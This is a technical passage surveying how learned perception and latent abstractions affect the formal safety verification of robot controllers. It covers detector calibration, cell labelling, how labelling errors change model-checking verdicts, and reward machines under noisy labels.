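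The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* is weaker than these results. It guarantees that the real latent state stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ, but it does not cover the detector. A violation can still occur inside the tube if the detector scores a violating state above η. One could add the detector's miss rate at each step to δ, but if both were 0.1 and the plan had 10 steps, the total would be 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

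Nath and colleagues also chose loose levels, 0.1 for two of the tasks and 0.4 for the rope. If 0.4 applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only that the robot stays in the tube for at least 60 per cent of plans. A rope plan covers 10 steps, while the episodes in the training data averaged about 80. The theorem therefore does little to explain the good safety record, which is an experimental result.

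Two of the method's assumptions also look doubtful. First, the planner replaces the transition model with a linear approximation around the plan, and the theorem doesn't account for the resulting error. Second, the main text says the calibration transitions were held out, but an appendix says they came from the same expert runs used to train the models. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so the tubes may be too narrow.

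Third, the researchers calibrated the detector on violating scenes sampled from throughout the forbidden region. A robot that enters gradually first meets scenes near the edge, which are the hardest to classify. Suppose a tenth of the calibration scenes lie near the edge, and the detector misses half of those and none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 5 per cent, but it misses half the violations that occur as the robot crosses the boundary. Calibrating on scenes just inside the boundary would give a more relevant threshold.

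The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it assumes | What it bounds | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold for single examples | New hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards | The average chance of accepting a new hazard | A new type of hazard, a change in the robot's behaviour, or treating frames of one video as separate examples |
| Conformal threshold for whole runs | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | The average chance of a miss anywhere in a run | Longer runs, or a robot that carries on after the filter intervenes |
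| Perception contract | Every output is in the allowed set, and the equations of motion are known | All behaviour of the robot in the stated environments | An output outside the set, or an environment outside the tested range |
| Measurement-robust barrier | The measurement error has a known limit | The barrier's value at every state consistent with the measurement | A larger error, or a hazard that the measurement doesn't reveal |
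| Zonotope through the encoder (Wu and colleagues) | The physical state is known to within fixed limits, and the transition model is accurate | The barrier's lowest value over all possible latent states | Large transition errors, as in their own test |
| Conformal tubes (Nath and colleagues) | Prediction errors in use are exchangeable with those in calibration, and the linear approximation is accurate | The chance that the latent state leaves the tube during one plan | Calibration on training data, strongly curved dynamics, or a detector that misses hazards inside the tube |

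## Assigning labels to the cells of a finite abstraction

Calibration and contracts bound a detector's error on individual states, but a model checker needs one label for each cell. The simplest case is a label-respecting partition, in which all the states in a cell agree on every atomic proposition. If Φ(x) is the latent state of a physical state x, the condition is:

if Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are in the same cell, then L(x) = L(x′)

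The states in a cell must agree on every proposition in the formula. The cell can then take their shared label, and grouping them adds no error. If no state in a cell is a collision but only some are in the loading bay, its states agree on "collision" but not on "in the bay".

If any fiber is mixed, no partition of the latent space respects the labels, because all states in a fiber map to the same latent point and therefore fall in the same cell. Smaller cells can only remove mixing caused by grouping different latent states.

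### How clustering mixes labels

One way to make cells is to cluster recorded latent states by distance. The common k-means method chooses groups to minimise the total squared distance between each point and the centre of its group, without using the labels.

Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state has two coordinates. One follows the brightness of the floor and the other follows the gap to the nearest pallet. The recordings contain four states:

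- (0, 0), touching a pallet on a dark floor
- (0, 0.5), clear of the pallet on a dark floor
- (10, 0), touching a pallet on a bright floor
- (10, 0.5), clear of the pallet on a bright floor

Grouping these states by brightness gives a total squared distance of 0.25, while grouping them by contact gives 100. With two clusters, k-means therefore groups by brightness, and each cluster contains one collision and one safe state.

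Using more clusters helps, but cells on the boundary of the predicate stay mixed. A straight boundary across a two-dimensional latent space divided into a 10 by 10 grid passes through about 10 of the 100 cells. In a 20 by 20 grid, it passes through about 20 of the 400, so the share of mixed cells halves but their number doubles.

### Split the cell, call it unsafe, or call it unknown

Splitting a mixed cell keeps the most information, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Halving a cell along every axis produces 4 smaller cells in two dimensions and about a million in 20. Splitting only along the direction that best separates the labels takes less computation, though some cells on the boundary will usually stay mixed.

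The builder can instead label a cell unsafe if any of its members is unsafe. This prevents false safes, as long as the builder knows about every unsafe member, but it turns all the safe members into false alarms. (The overlap in the maze experiment measured this cost for recorded transitions.)

Which label is cautious depends on how the formula uses the proposition. Suppose the robot must stay out of the loading bay until the lorry has left, and must eventually enter the bay:

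(¬bay U lorry_gone) ∧ ◇bay

No single true-or-false label for a mixed cell is cautious for both halves of the formula. The cautious label is "in the bay" for the first half, because the robot might be there too early, and "not in the bay" for the second half, because the robot might never have arrived.

A third label, "unknown", solves this. Reed and colleagues implement it with two symbols for each proposition, one for "in the bay" and one for "not in the bay". A cell gets a symbol only if it applies to every state that can map there, so a mixed cell gets neither. They then rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single propositions, and replace each ¬bay with the symbol for "not in the bay". As a result, a mixed cell doesn't count as outside the bay in the first half of the formula or as inside it in the second. An ordinary model checker can process the result because it treats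 a missing symbol as false.

### Why a majority vote is unsound

Another rule is to give each cell the label that most of its samples have, but this can hide unsafe states. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 samples, of which 3 are unsafe. A majority vote labels the cell safe, and the label's accuracy, the usual measure, is 99.7 per cent. But the model checker will treat every state in the cell as safe, so it may report that no run reaches an unsafe state, although the data contain three.

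The error may not be small in practice. If the robot passes through the cell 100 times, and each visit independently has a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe visit is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. That chance could be much higher if the controller tends to enter the cell near its unsafe corner. Requiring 99.9 per cent agreement instead of a simple majority would keep this cell from being labelled safe, but cells with a smaller unsafe region could still be mislabelled.

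Unless a recheck shows that all three samples were mislabelled, the safe label is wrong.

### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose that none of the 1,000 samples is unsafe. If a share p of the cell is unsafe, the probability that 1,000 independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.3 per cent of the cell is unsafe, the same share as in the cell with three unsafe samples. Doubling the number of samples roughly halves this bound, but it never reaches zero.

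Like a conformal bound, this bound holds only for the distribution that produced the samples, so samples from a cautious driver provide little evidence about a faster driver.

A 95 per cent bound for each cell does not give 95 per cent confidence in the whole abstraction. With 500 cells, about 25 of the bounds could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them, an engineer can allow each one an error probability of 0.05/500 = 0.0001. With 1,000 samples per cell, none of them unsafe, the bound on each cell's unsafe share then rises from 0.3 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Getting back to 0.3 per cent takes about 3,070 such samples per cell, or 1.5 million in total.

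To show that a cell contains no unsafe states, the engineer must account for the states between the samples. Suppose every physical state that maps to the cell is within 5 centimetres of a sampled one, and the smallest sampled gap to an obstacle is 8 centimetres. Moving the robot by 5 centimetres can't reduce the gap by more than 5 centimetres, so the gap is at least 3 centimetres throughout the cell. The distances between states must be measured in physical space rather than latent space, because two physical states with very different gaps can map to the same latent point.

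### Carrying whole regions into latent space

Reed and colleagues use a similar argument to label cells. Instead of sampling each cell and asking what it contains, they start from an unsafe physical region r. The convex hull of N encoded samples, enlarged by a distance ε, satisfies:

Pr(the enlarged hull contains the encoding of all of r) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee covers the whole region rather than a fraction of it because the encoder has a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the encoding of an unsampled state can be from that of a nearby sampled one. The required enlargement ε grows with that constant. In a two-dimensional latent space, ε shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving ε takes four times as many samples. Reed and colleagues used 500,000 samples.

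This works efficiently only because the encoder is restricted. Each of its outputs must be a convex function of the input, so a straight line between two points on the function's graph never passes below the graph. The encoder must also have strictly increasing activation functions and weight matrices of full rank. These restrictions ensure that the edge of an encoded convex region comes from the edge of the original region, so samples can outline the encoded region without a computationally intensive analysis of the whole network.

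The restrictions also prevent folding, in which an encoder maps separate parts of the physical space to the same latent point. Reed and colleagues give an example of an ordinary two-layer network whose output has identical peaks at (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and is zero between them. Each fiber of their restricted encoder is connected, but it can still be mixed because it can cross the edge of an obstacle.

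They also justify convexity by saying that it makes decoding a latent point z a convex optimisation problem: find the physical state x that minimises ‖Φ(x) − z‖. This looks doubtful, because the distance between a convex function's value and a target need not be convex. For example, eˣ is convex but |eˣ − 1| is not. The problem would affect how they translate verified cells back into physical states, but not the verification itself.

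In theory, the cells stop exactly at the edges of the encoded regions. The implementation needs box-shaped cells, so it uses a grid that is finer near those edges. A box counts as unsafe if it touches an enlarged unsafe region, and as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal region.

### How the three result sets arise

Even with cautious labels, one latent state can have several possible successors. Reed and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which the next value of x is x + y and the next value of y is 0.1x − y. The encoder keeps only z = x + y, so the next latent state is 1.1x. If z is 1, the physical state might be (1, 0), which leads to 1.1, or (0, 1), which leads to 0. The abstraction has to include transitions for all of these successors, with an allowance for regression error. The model checker then sorts the cells into three sets:

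- "Satisfies" cells, from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.
- "Violates" cells, from which no path does.
- Undecided cells, from which some paths succeed and others fail.

In the largest case study, one undecided cell near an obstacle contained the starting points of both a safe run and a run that ended in a collision, so neither verdict would have been right for the whole cell. Reed and colleagues split undecided cells that have transitions to decided ones and run the check again. Each check took less than a second, but ten rounds of splitting took two hours, most of it spent recomputing the transitions.

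All four case studies used a two-dimensional latent space. The table gives averages over five trials:

| System | Latent volume that satisfies the requirement | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, no obstacle | 99.999% | 8 minutes |
| 6 variables, no obstacle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 variables, one obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 variables, robot with range sensor | 48% | 104 minutes |

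For comparison, they also built an abstraction of the six-variable system directly in its original space. After 51 minutes, the only states from which it could certify that the system reaches the goal were those already in the goal, so compression helped a great deal. However, the percentages refer to latent volume, and two latent cells of equal area may represent very different amounts of physical space.

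The "violates" verdict is less reliable than the "satisfies" verdict. In the six-variable system with an obstacle, only about 40 per cent of the runs that started in "violates" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the enlarged unsafe set, but mixed fibers are probably a large part of the reason. The system has three independent variables, so two latent coordinates can't fully distinguish states that clear the obstacle from states inside it. "Violates" therefore means that every path in the abstraction fails, but the physical system may still succeed.

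The stated confidence of 99.99 per cent for "satisfies" verdicts covers only the mapping of regions into latent space. The transitions depend on separate assumptions, including that the regression has enough data and that the motion is smooth enough for it. Range readings jump when an obstacle's edge comes into view, so the motion of the 26-variable system is not smooth. Reed and colleagues argue that their model covers these jumps with a larger set of possible successors, which leaves more cells undecided.

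### Copying the label into the latent state

If a program can compute the true label of every physical state, it can write that label into the latent state. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, do this with latent states that are strings of bits. They reserve one bit for each atomic proposition, fill those bits from the known labelling function, and let the encoder learn the rest. Two physical states with different labels then differ in at least one reserved bit, so they can't share a latent state. This method needs neither clustering nor a detector.

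*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) keeps this design but trains the model differently. The earlier method tended to collapse many physical states into a few latent ones, and its training loss was only a proxy for the quantities in the error bounds. The new method puts those quantities into the loss and trains up to ten times faster. Both methods produce a simplified policy that acts on the latent states, and the guarantees apply only to that policy.

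The labels of real states are exact, but the model must predict the label bits of the next state and can get them wrong. Suppose the next state is a goal with probability 1/2 and unsafe with probability 1/2, but never both. A model that predicts each bit independently assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both and 1/4 to a state that is neither. Its probability of reaching the goal safely is then 1/4 instead of 1/2. The 2021 method predicted the bits independently, while the 2023 method predicts each bit given the previous ones.

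Prediction errors of this kind count towards the transition loss, L_P. This is the average difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next latent state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For requirements such as reaching a goal safely, Delgrange and colleagues prove that:

average error in the discounted probability ≤ γ·L_P/(1 − γ)

The discount factor γ gives less weight to events further in the future. The table shows the 2023 results on five standard control tasks, all with γ = 0.99. The bound is calculated here from the formula and the reported loss. The last column gives the model's discounted probability of failing the task:

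| Task | Latent states | L_P (estimated upper bound) | Bound on the error | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous for every task. To bound the error at 0.05, L_P would have to be about 0.0005. A smaller γ gives a smaller bound, but then the result mostly ignores failures more than a few steps ahead.

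The models may be much better than these bounds suggest. The estimate of L_P is the average of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual next state. If two successors are equally likely and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that randomness inflates the estimate in this way, but the formal guarantee still can't rule out a large error.

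The failure probabilities in the last column are discounted, so later failures count for less. A value of 0.070 could mean a 7 per cent chance of failing immediately, or a certain failure about 265 steps later, since 0.99²⁶⁵ is about 0.07.

The bound is also an average over the states that the simplified policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues give a separate bound for two physical states that share a latent state, but it grows as the policy visits those states less often. This second bound is therefore weakest for states the policy rarely visits, which may include the dangerous ones.

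These bounds don't cover errors in the labels, which the method assumes are correct. The simplified policy also reads the reserved bits, so the true label has to be available whenever the robot runs, not just during training. A robot with only a camera would have to fill those bits with a detector's output. The bounds would then apply to the probability that the detector reports a collision, and the engineer would have to account separately for collisions it misses.

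Later work has extended the method without removing this assumption. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains four latent policies, one for each direction out of a room, and reuses them in larger layouts with similar rooms. It reports a bound on the transition loss for each policy. The world model in *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) has no labels, and the paper's guarantees concern the agent's total reward.

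*Deep SPI* also shows why an abstraction that suits one policy may not suit another. In one example, the encoder merges a common state and a rare one because they have almost the same value under the current policy, which rarely takes a certain action. That action earns a reward in the common state and a large penalty in the rare one. If the agent learns from the common state to take the action every time, its overall return becomes negative. Reserved label bits would prevent this merger only if the two states had different labels, so they would not separate two states that are both safe now but in which the same next action has different effects.

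Rarely visited regions also have almost no effect on the training losses, so a low average loss is weak evidence about them. Delgrange suggests that the verifier mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified. Similarly, an engineer can label a cell "unknown" if it has too few independent samples, even if all of them are safe.

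## How wrong labels change a model-checking verdict

The formula determines whether a wrong label makes a verdict too lenient or too strict. For □¬collision ("never collide"), the model checker searches for a run that reaches a state labelled "collision". A false safe removes that label from a state, which can hide the only run that breaks the rule and let a false claim pass. A false alarm adds the label, which can make a true claim fail but can't make a false one pass.

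False alarms are also easier to find than false passes. When the check fails, an engineer can look at the last state of the counterexample and see that nothing collided, but when it passes, there is no run to inspect.

The rule "every alarm is followed by a stop", □(alarm → ◇stop), behaves differently. If the detector misses an alarm, the rule requires nothing at that point. If it imagines a stop, the rule counts an alarm as answered when it wasn't. Either mistake can make a false claim pass. A third rule, that the robot never stops without an alarm, reverses these directions:

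| Formula | Errors that can make a false claim pass | Errors that can make a true claim fail |
|---|---|---|
| □¬collision | Missed collision | Imagined collision |
| □(alarm → ◇stop) | Missed alarm, imagined stop | Imagined alarm, missed stop |
| □(stop → alarm) | Missed stop, imagined alarm | Imagined stop, missed alarm |

Rewriting each φ → ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ and moving every "not" inwards until it applies to a single proposition shows which labelling errors are dangerous for any formula. Missing labels are dangerous for a proposition that then appears only with "not", and extra labels are dangerous for one that appears only without it. If a proposition appears in both forms, both kinds of error are dangerous. This is true of "bay" in the loading-bay formula and of "alarm" in a requirement that combines the last two rules in the table.

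Assumptions are easy to get wrong here. Suppose a proof claims that the robot never collides provided people stay out of its lane:

(□¬person_in_lane) → □¬collision

A detector that often falsely reports people in the lane makes this formula less strict, even though such a detector sounds cautious. Each false report violates the formula's assumption, so the claim holds however many collisions the run contains.

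### One chain with three labellings

The size of the effect depends on how runs pass through the mislabelled states. Consider a robot whose behaviour forms a Markov chain with five states:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Cruising | 0.97 |
| Cruising | Close pass | 0.02 |
| Cruising | Goal | 0.01 |
| Close pass | Cruising | 0.90 |
| Close pass | Hard contact | 0.02 |
| Close pass | Light contact | 0.08 |

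The robot starts in the cruising state, and the goal and both kinds of contact end the run. When it stops cruising, it enters a close pass with probability 0.02/0.03 = 2/3 and otherwise reaches the goal. A close pass leads to contact with probability 0.10 and back to cruising with probability 0.90. The probability x that the run ends in contact therefore satisfies:

x = 2/3 × (0.10 + 0.90x), which gives x = 1/6

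Now suppose the detector recognises hard contact but misses light contact. The checker replaces 0.10 with 0.02 and gets 1/30. A second detector recognises both kinds of contact but also labels every close pass "contact", so the checker reports the probability of ever reaching a close pass, 2/3. The verdicts on two possible limits are:

| Labelling | Reported probability of contact | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% |
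|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/6 | Fails | Passes |
| Light contact missed | 1/30 | Passes | Passes |
| Close passes labelled "contact" | 2/3 | Fails | Fails |

The first detector makes the robot look five times safer than it is, and a 5 per cent limit passes when it should fail.

That detector would be right on about 99.8 per cent of the states the robot visits in an ordinary accuracy test. A spell of cruising lasts 1/0.03, or about 33.3 steps, on average. Another spell follows with probability 2/3 × 0.90 = 0.6, so a run contains an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 spells. An average run therefore has about 83.3 visits to the cruising state, 1.7 to the close pass and 1 to a final state, or 86 in all. The detector is wrong only when the run ends in light contact, which happens in 0.133 of runs, so its error rate is 0.133/86, or about 0.2 per cent.

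Almost all of that accuracy comes from cruising, when there is nothing to detect. If the robot cruised twice as long between events, and the odds of a close pass versus reaching the goal stayed the same, the detector's accuracy would rise to about 99.9 per cent. The checker would still return 1/30 instead of the true figure of 1/6.

### A bound from the runs that contain a mistake

The useful quantity is the probability that a run visits at least one mislabelled state. Call it v. Let p be the probability that a run satisfies the formula under the correct labels, and p̂ the probability under the detector's labels. Then:

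|p − p̂| ≤ v

This holds because a run that visits no mislabelled state gets the same sequence of labels from both labellings. Whether a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula depends only on that sequence, so the verdict on the run is also the same. The verdicts can therefore differ only on runs that visit a mislabelled state. Those runs have total probability v, so the probabilities of satisfying the formula under the two labellings differ by at most v.

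The proof works for any linear temporal logic formula and doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. If v counts the runs that contain at least one wrong label, the proof also covers a detector with memory, which may label the same state differently on different visits.

For the detector that misses light contact, v is the probability of ending in light contact, 2/15. The error is 1/6 − 1/30, which is also 2/15, so the bound can't be improved in general. For the detector that flags close passes, v is 2/3 but the error is 1/2. The error is smaller than v because some close passes do lead to contact, and in those runs the early label doesn't change the verdict.

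For "never collide", an engineer can ignore the false alarms. A run with a real contact contains either a contact that the detector labelled or one that it missed, so:

true probability of contact ≤ reported probability + probability that a run contains a missed contact

With the first detector, this gives 1/30 + 2/15 = 1/6, which is exact. The second detector misses nothing, so the reported 2/3 is already a valid upper limit, though not a very helpful one.

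The best way to estimate v is to record complete runs, label them correctly, and count the runs in which the detector makes any mistake. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent runs, v is at most about 1 per cent for runs like those recorded, with 95 per cent confidence. If the engineer knows only the error rate per visited state, v is at most that rate times the average number of visits per run. (The same argument justifies summing the per-step bounds for a calibrated detector.) To guarantee through this bound that v is at most 0.01 in this chain, the detector can be wrong on no more than 0.01/86 of visited states, which means an accuracy of nearly 99.99 per cent.

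None of this covers errors in the transition probabilities. If the real robot makes close passes twice as often as the model predicts, it will encounter the mislabelled contacts more often, so v calculated from the model will be too low.

### Checking with unknown labels

Bounding v requires correct labels to compare against. Often the engineer knows only which labels are doubtful, perhaps because a cell is mixed or has too few samples. Three-valued model checking carries that doubt through to the verdict. In 1999, Bruns and Godefroid used three-valued temporal logic on partly known models without probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Panduranga Rao, 2017) applies the idea to Markov chains in which each proposition may be true, false or unknown in each state.

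The logical operators follow natural rules. "False and unknown" is false, because the unknown part can't rescue it, while "true and unknown" is unknown. A single run can then satisfy a formula, violate it or leave it undecided. For the requirement that the formula hold with probability at least θ, the verdict is:

- true, if the runs known to satisfy the formula have probability at least θ
- false, if the runs known to violate it have probability greater than 1 − θ
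- unknown, otherwise

(The paper has "at least 1 − θ" in the second condition, which makes a requirement both true and false when the probability is exactly θ.)

An ordinary model checker can compute this verdict in two passes. Like Reed and colleagues, Arora and Panduranga Rao first give each negated proposition, such as ¬contact, its own symbol. They mark that symbol unknown wherever "contact" is unknown. The first pass treats every unknown as false, and the verdict is true if the requirement still holds. The second pass treats every unknown as true, and the verdict is false if the requirement still fails. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown. They ran both passes in the unmodified model checker PRISM.

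In the robot's chain, suppose the light-contact state has the label "unknown" for the proposition "contact". Treating it as no contact gives a contact probability of 1/30, and treating it as contact gives 1/6. The answer is therefore an interval from 1/30 to 1/6, and its usefulness depends on the limit:

| Limit on the probability of contact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2% | Fails, whatever light contact turns out to be |
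| 5% | Unknown |
| 20% | Passes, whatever light contact turns out to be |

Whether a light touch counts as contact doesn't affect the verdict with a 20 per cent limit, but it decides the verdict with a 5 per cent limit. In that case, the engineer should go back to the definition or the recordings before refining anything else. When several states are unknown, an engineer can resolve each one in turn and see which narrows the interval most. If the close-pass state were unknown as well, the interval would run from 1/30 to 2/3, and checking the recordings of close passes would narrow it more than checking those of light contacts.

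Arora and Panduranga Rao constructed examples that show how quickly unknown labels turn definite verdicts into "unknown". One example required a proposition to hold at the next step with probability at least θ, and they tried nine values of θ, from 0.1 to 0.9. A chain with few unknown labels gave "true" for the two lowest values, "unknown" for the next three and "false" for the four highest. When they made more labels unknown without changing the transitions, every value above 0.2 gave "unknown".

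Some of these unknown verdicts are unnecessary. Suppose we don't know whether a run's final state is inside the loading bay. The formula "the robot ends inside the bay or outside it" must still be true. But the method treats "inside" and "outside" as separate unknowns, so the first pass sets both to false and gives probability 0, while the second sets both to true and gives 1. The resulting interval is valid but uninformative. This problem doesn't arise when each proposition in a formula appears only with "not" or only without it.

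A confidently wrong label is a more serious problem, because the interval covers only the states marked unknown. If the detector labels light contact "safe" with high confidence, both passes return 1/30. To combine the two methods, the engineer can widen the interval by the probability that a run reaches a state with a confidently wrong label.

### Errors that repeat

A learned detector's errors are usually correlated across steps, because similar frames produce similar latent states and so similar mistakes. In a mixed fiber, the same mistake recurs at every visit. Many detectors return a probability instead of a label, and if the model draws a new random label from that probability at every step, it treats these errors as independent.

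*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how far this assumption can mislead an agent. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and outputs rewards as a task progresses. Its state plays the same role as the model checker's automaton state q, so label errors affect both in the same way.

Their running example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. For one cell, it believes there is a 0.3 probability that digging yields gold. If each dig is an independent chance, the belief that the robot has gold grows as follows:

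- after one dig, 0.3
- after two digs, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51
- after k digs, 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is about 0.97 for ten digs

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so ten digs there produce the same metal each time and the correct belief stays at 0.3.

Treating label errors as independent between frames makes a goal such as "eventually find gold" look too likely to succeed. For "never collide", it causes false alarms, because a lasting doubt about one harmless object is counted again in every frame until a collision looks nearly certain. The assumption becomes dangerous when a proof relies on repeated chances to notice something. Suppose a detector misses contact in 10 per cent of frames and each contact lasts five frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing all five would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the detector misses a contact because of its angle to the camera,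 it will probably miss it in every frame, and the probability of missing all five could be as high as one in ten.

A model checker can handle this correctly if the hidden fact is part of the state. For the gold, the model draws "this cell contains gold" once, with probability 0.3, and keeps the result for the rest of the run. The checker then returns 0.3 however often the robot digs. But each uncertain fact doubles the number of combinations to track, so ten uncertain cells need 1,024.

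*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) describes a related method for runs that have already happened. The method uses the recorded actions and observations to calculate the probability of each sequence of hidden states that could have produced them. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences that satisfy the formula gives the probability that the run satisfied it. Each sequence is internally consistent, so within it the gold is present at every dig or at none. The method needs a finite model with known transition and observation probabilities, and the paper applies it to monitoring, leaving model checking for later work.

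### Three ways to track an uncertain task

Li and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to keep track of the reward machine's state when its labels may be wrong:

- "Naive" takes the most likely label at each step and treats it as certain.
- "Independent belief updating" keeps a probability for each state of the machine and updates it at every step, as if each label were a separate draw.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" predicts the machine's state directly from everything the agent has seen and done, for example with a recurrent network trained on histories paired with the true state.

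Here, a method is consistent if it would give the correct probabilities when supplied with an ideal label predictor. All three methods are consistent if the agent can observe the full state of the environment; otherwise, only the third is.

Their counterexample for step-by-step updating applies to collisions. Suppose the robot detects a bump that is equally likely to be a pallet or a joint in the floor, so the belief in "a collision has happened" rises to 0.5. A moment later, the camera shows that there is no pallet in the aisle, so the correct belief is now 0. But a collision can't be undone, so the machine has no transition out of "a collision has happened". The updating rule can therefore never lower that state's probability, even when new evidence conclusively shows that an earlier label was wrong.

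The experiments used four simulated tasks. Besides gold mining, an agent had to drive past a traffic light to collect a package, clean a kitchen, and touch a pillar of a named colour with a robot car. The agents received correct rewards while training but never saw the correct labels. In three of the tasks, the methods led to clearly different behaviour:

| Task | Naive | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
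|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in a pyrite cell that it rates at 0.6, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

The traffic-light agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, and the naive method uses a threshold of one half. It therefore always concludes that no violation has occurred, even though the risk is substantial. The agent receives a penalty for running a red light, but only after it gets home, and nothing in its record shows what the penalty was for. Step-by-step updating works here, probably because each crossing is a single uncertain event rather than one fact read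 many times.

Each of three kitchen chores has a 1/3 chance of having been done already, and the agent can find out only by going in. Step-by-step updating treats every step spent outside as another 1/3 chance that a chore has been done, so after t steps the agent's belief that it is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps that is about 0.98 for each chore, and the agent has no reason to enter. The naive agent's assumption that none of the chores was done was also inaccurate, but it happened to lead the agent into the kitchen.

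In the colour task, all three methods produced good policies, but only temporal dependency modelling tracked the machine's state accurately on runs of random actions. Li and colleagues think the trained agents compensated by driving closer to the pillars, which made it clear whether they had touched one. Good task performance was therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with the true labels in every task. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. The paper acknowledges, in general terms, two drawbacks that matter for safety work. The predictor is specific to one reward machine, so a new formula needs a new predictor. The predictor also needs training examples of every transition, and the transition into "a collision has happened" may be among the rarest.

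A general-purpose labeller avoids the first drawback but not the problem of repeated errors. When asked only for the colour of the square the agent was on, GPT-4o supplied labels for the traffic-light task that were nearly as useful as those of a specially trained network, though its labels still went through one of the first two methods. Newer models may label better, but even a much better labeller can't detect a traffic light behind the agent.

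### Labels as probabilities from a sensor

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) builds uncertain labels into the definition of the decision process. In its noisy labelled Markov decision process, the labelling function returns the probability that each proposition is true, instead of the set of true propositions. This probability is calculated with Bayes' rule from the sensor's sensitivity (how often it reports an event that occurred), its specificity (how often it reports no event when none occurred) and how common the event is.

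Rare events make these probabilities low, as they did for the annotators' "unsafe" labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. When it reports coffee, the probability that there is a coffee machine is:

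(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If a collision occurred once in 10,000 steps and a sensor were 99 per cent accurate, the probability that a reported collision was real would be about 0.01. A naive method with a threshold of one half would therefore ignore every collision report from that sensor.

Both papers use the method to learn the reward machine from noisy runs while the agent learns to act. In the 2024 experiments, agents in the office had to fetch coffee, fetch coffee and post, or visit four places in order. A noisy sensor's report was correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the sensors for the first events in a task were noisy, the agents matched others that had a hand-written reward machine, except at 0.5 in the coffee-and-post task and at 0.8 and 0.5 in the four-place task. When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, training at 0.5 didn't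 finish within 24 hours, and the method was reliable only down to roughly 0.75.

Parać and colleagues also tested thresholds in the coffee task, with reports that were correct 80 per cent of the time. The agents learned well with a threshold of 0.7 but couldn't learn with a threshold of 0.9, because no report could reach it. One report in five was false and the lower threshold accepted all of these, so the paper's explanation for the good result, that this threshold recognises every proposition correctly, can't be quite right. The agents could probably do the task despite some wrong labels, but a single wrong label can invalidate a proof of "never collide".

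The 2026 paper replaces the table of action values with a neural network, which extends the method to continuous environments. Parac and colleagues report that the method again performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines and better than a recurrent network without a reward machine.

However, these results provide little evidence about repeated errors. Both papers assume that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor's current reading, and both update the belief one step at a time, using the same form of update that failed in the kitchen. The method suits a sensor whose faults occur at random, but it would probably do badly with a detector that makes the same mistake every time the robot returns to the same place.

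Learning the automaton from noisy runs is also risky for safety rules. The learner may leave some examples unexplained to keep the automaton simple, and it gives less weight to rare examples because they may be noise. Parac and colleagues recognise that this can discard valid but rare behaviour, so they add examples generated from the current automaton to preserve what it already contains. This does not help with hazards that the automaton never contained. For a safety requirement, people should write the automaton or formula themselves and leave only the labels to be learned.

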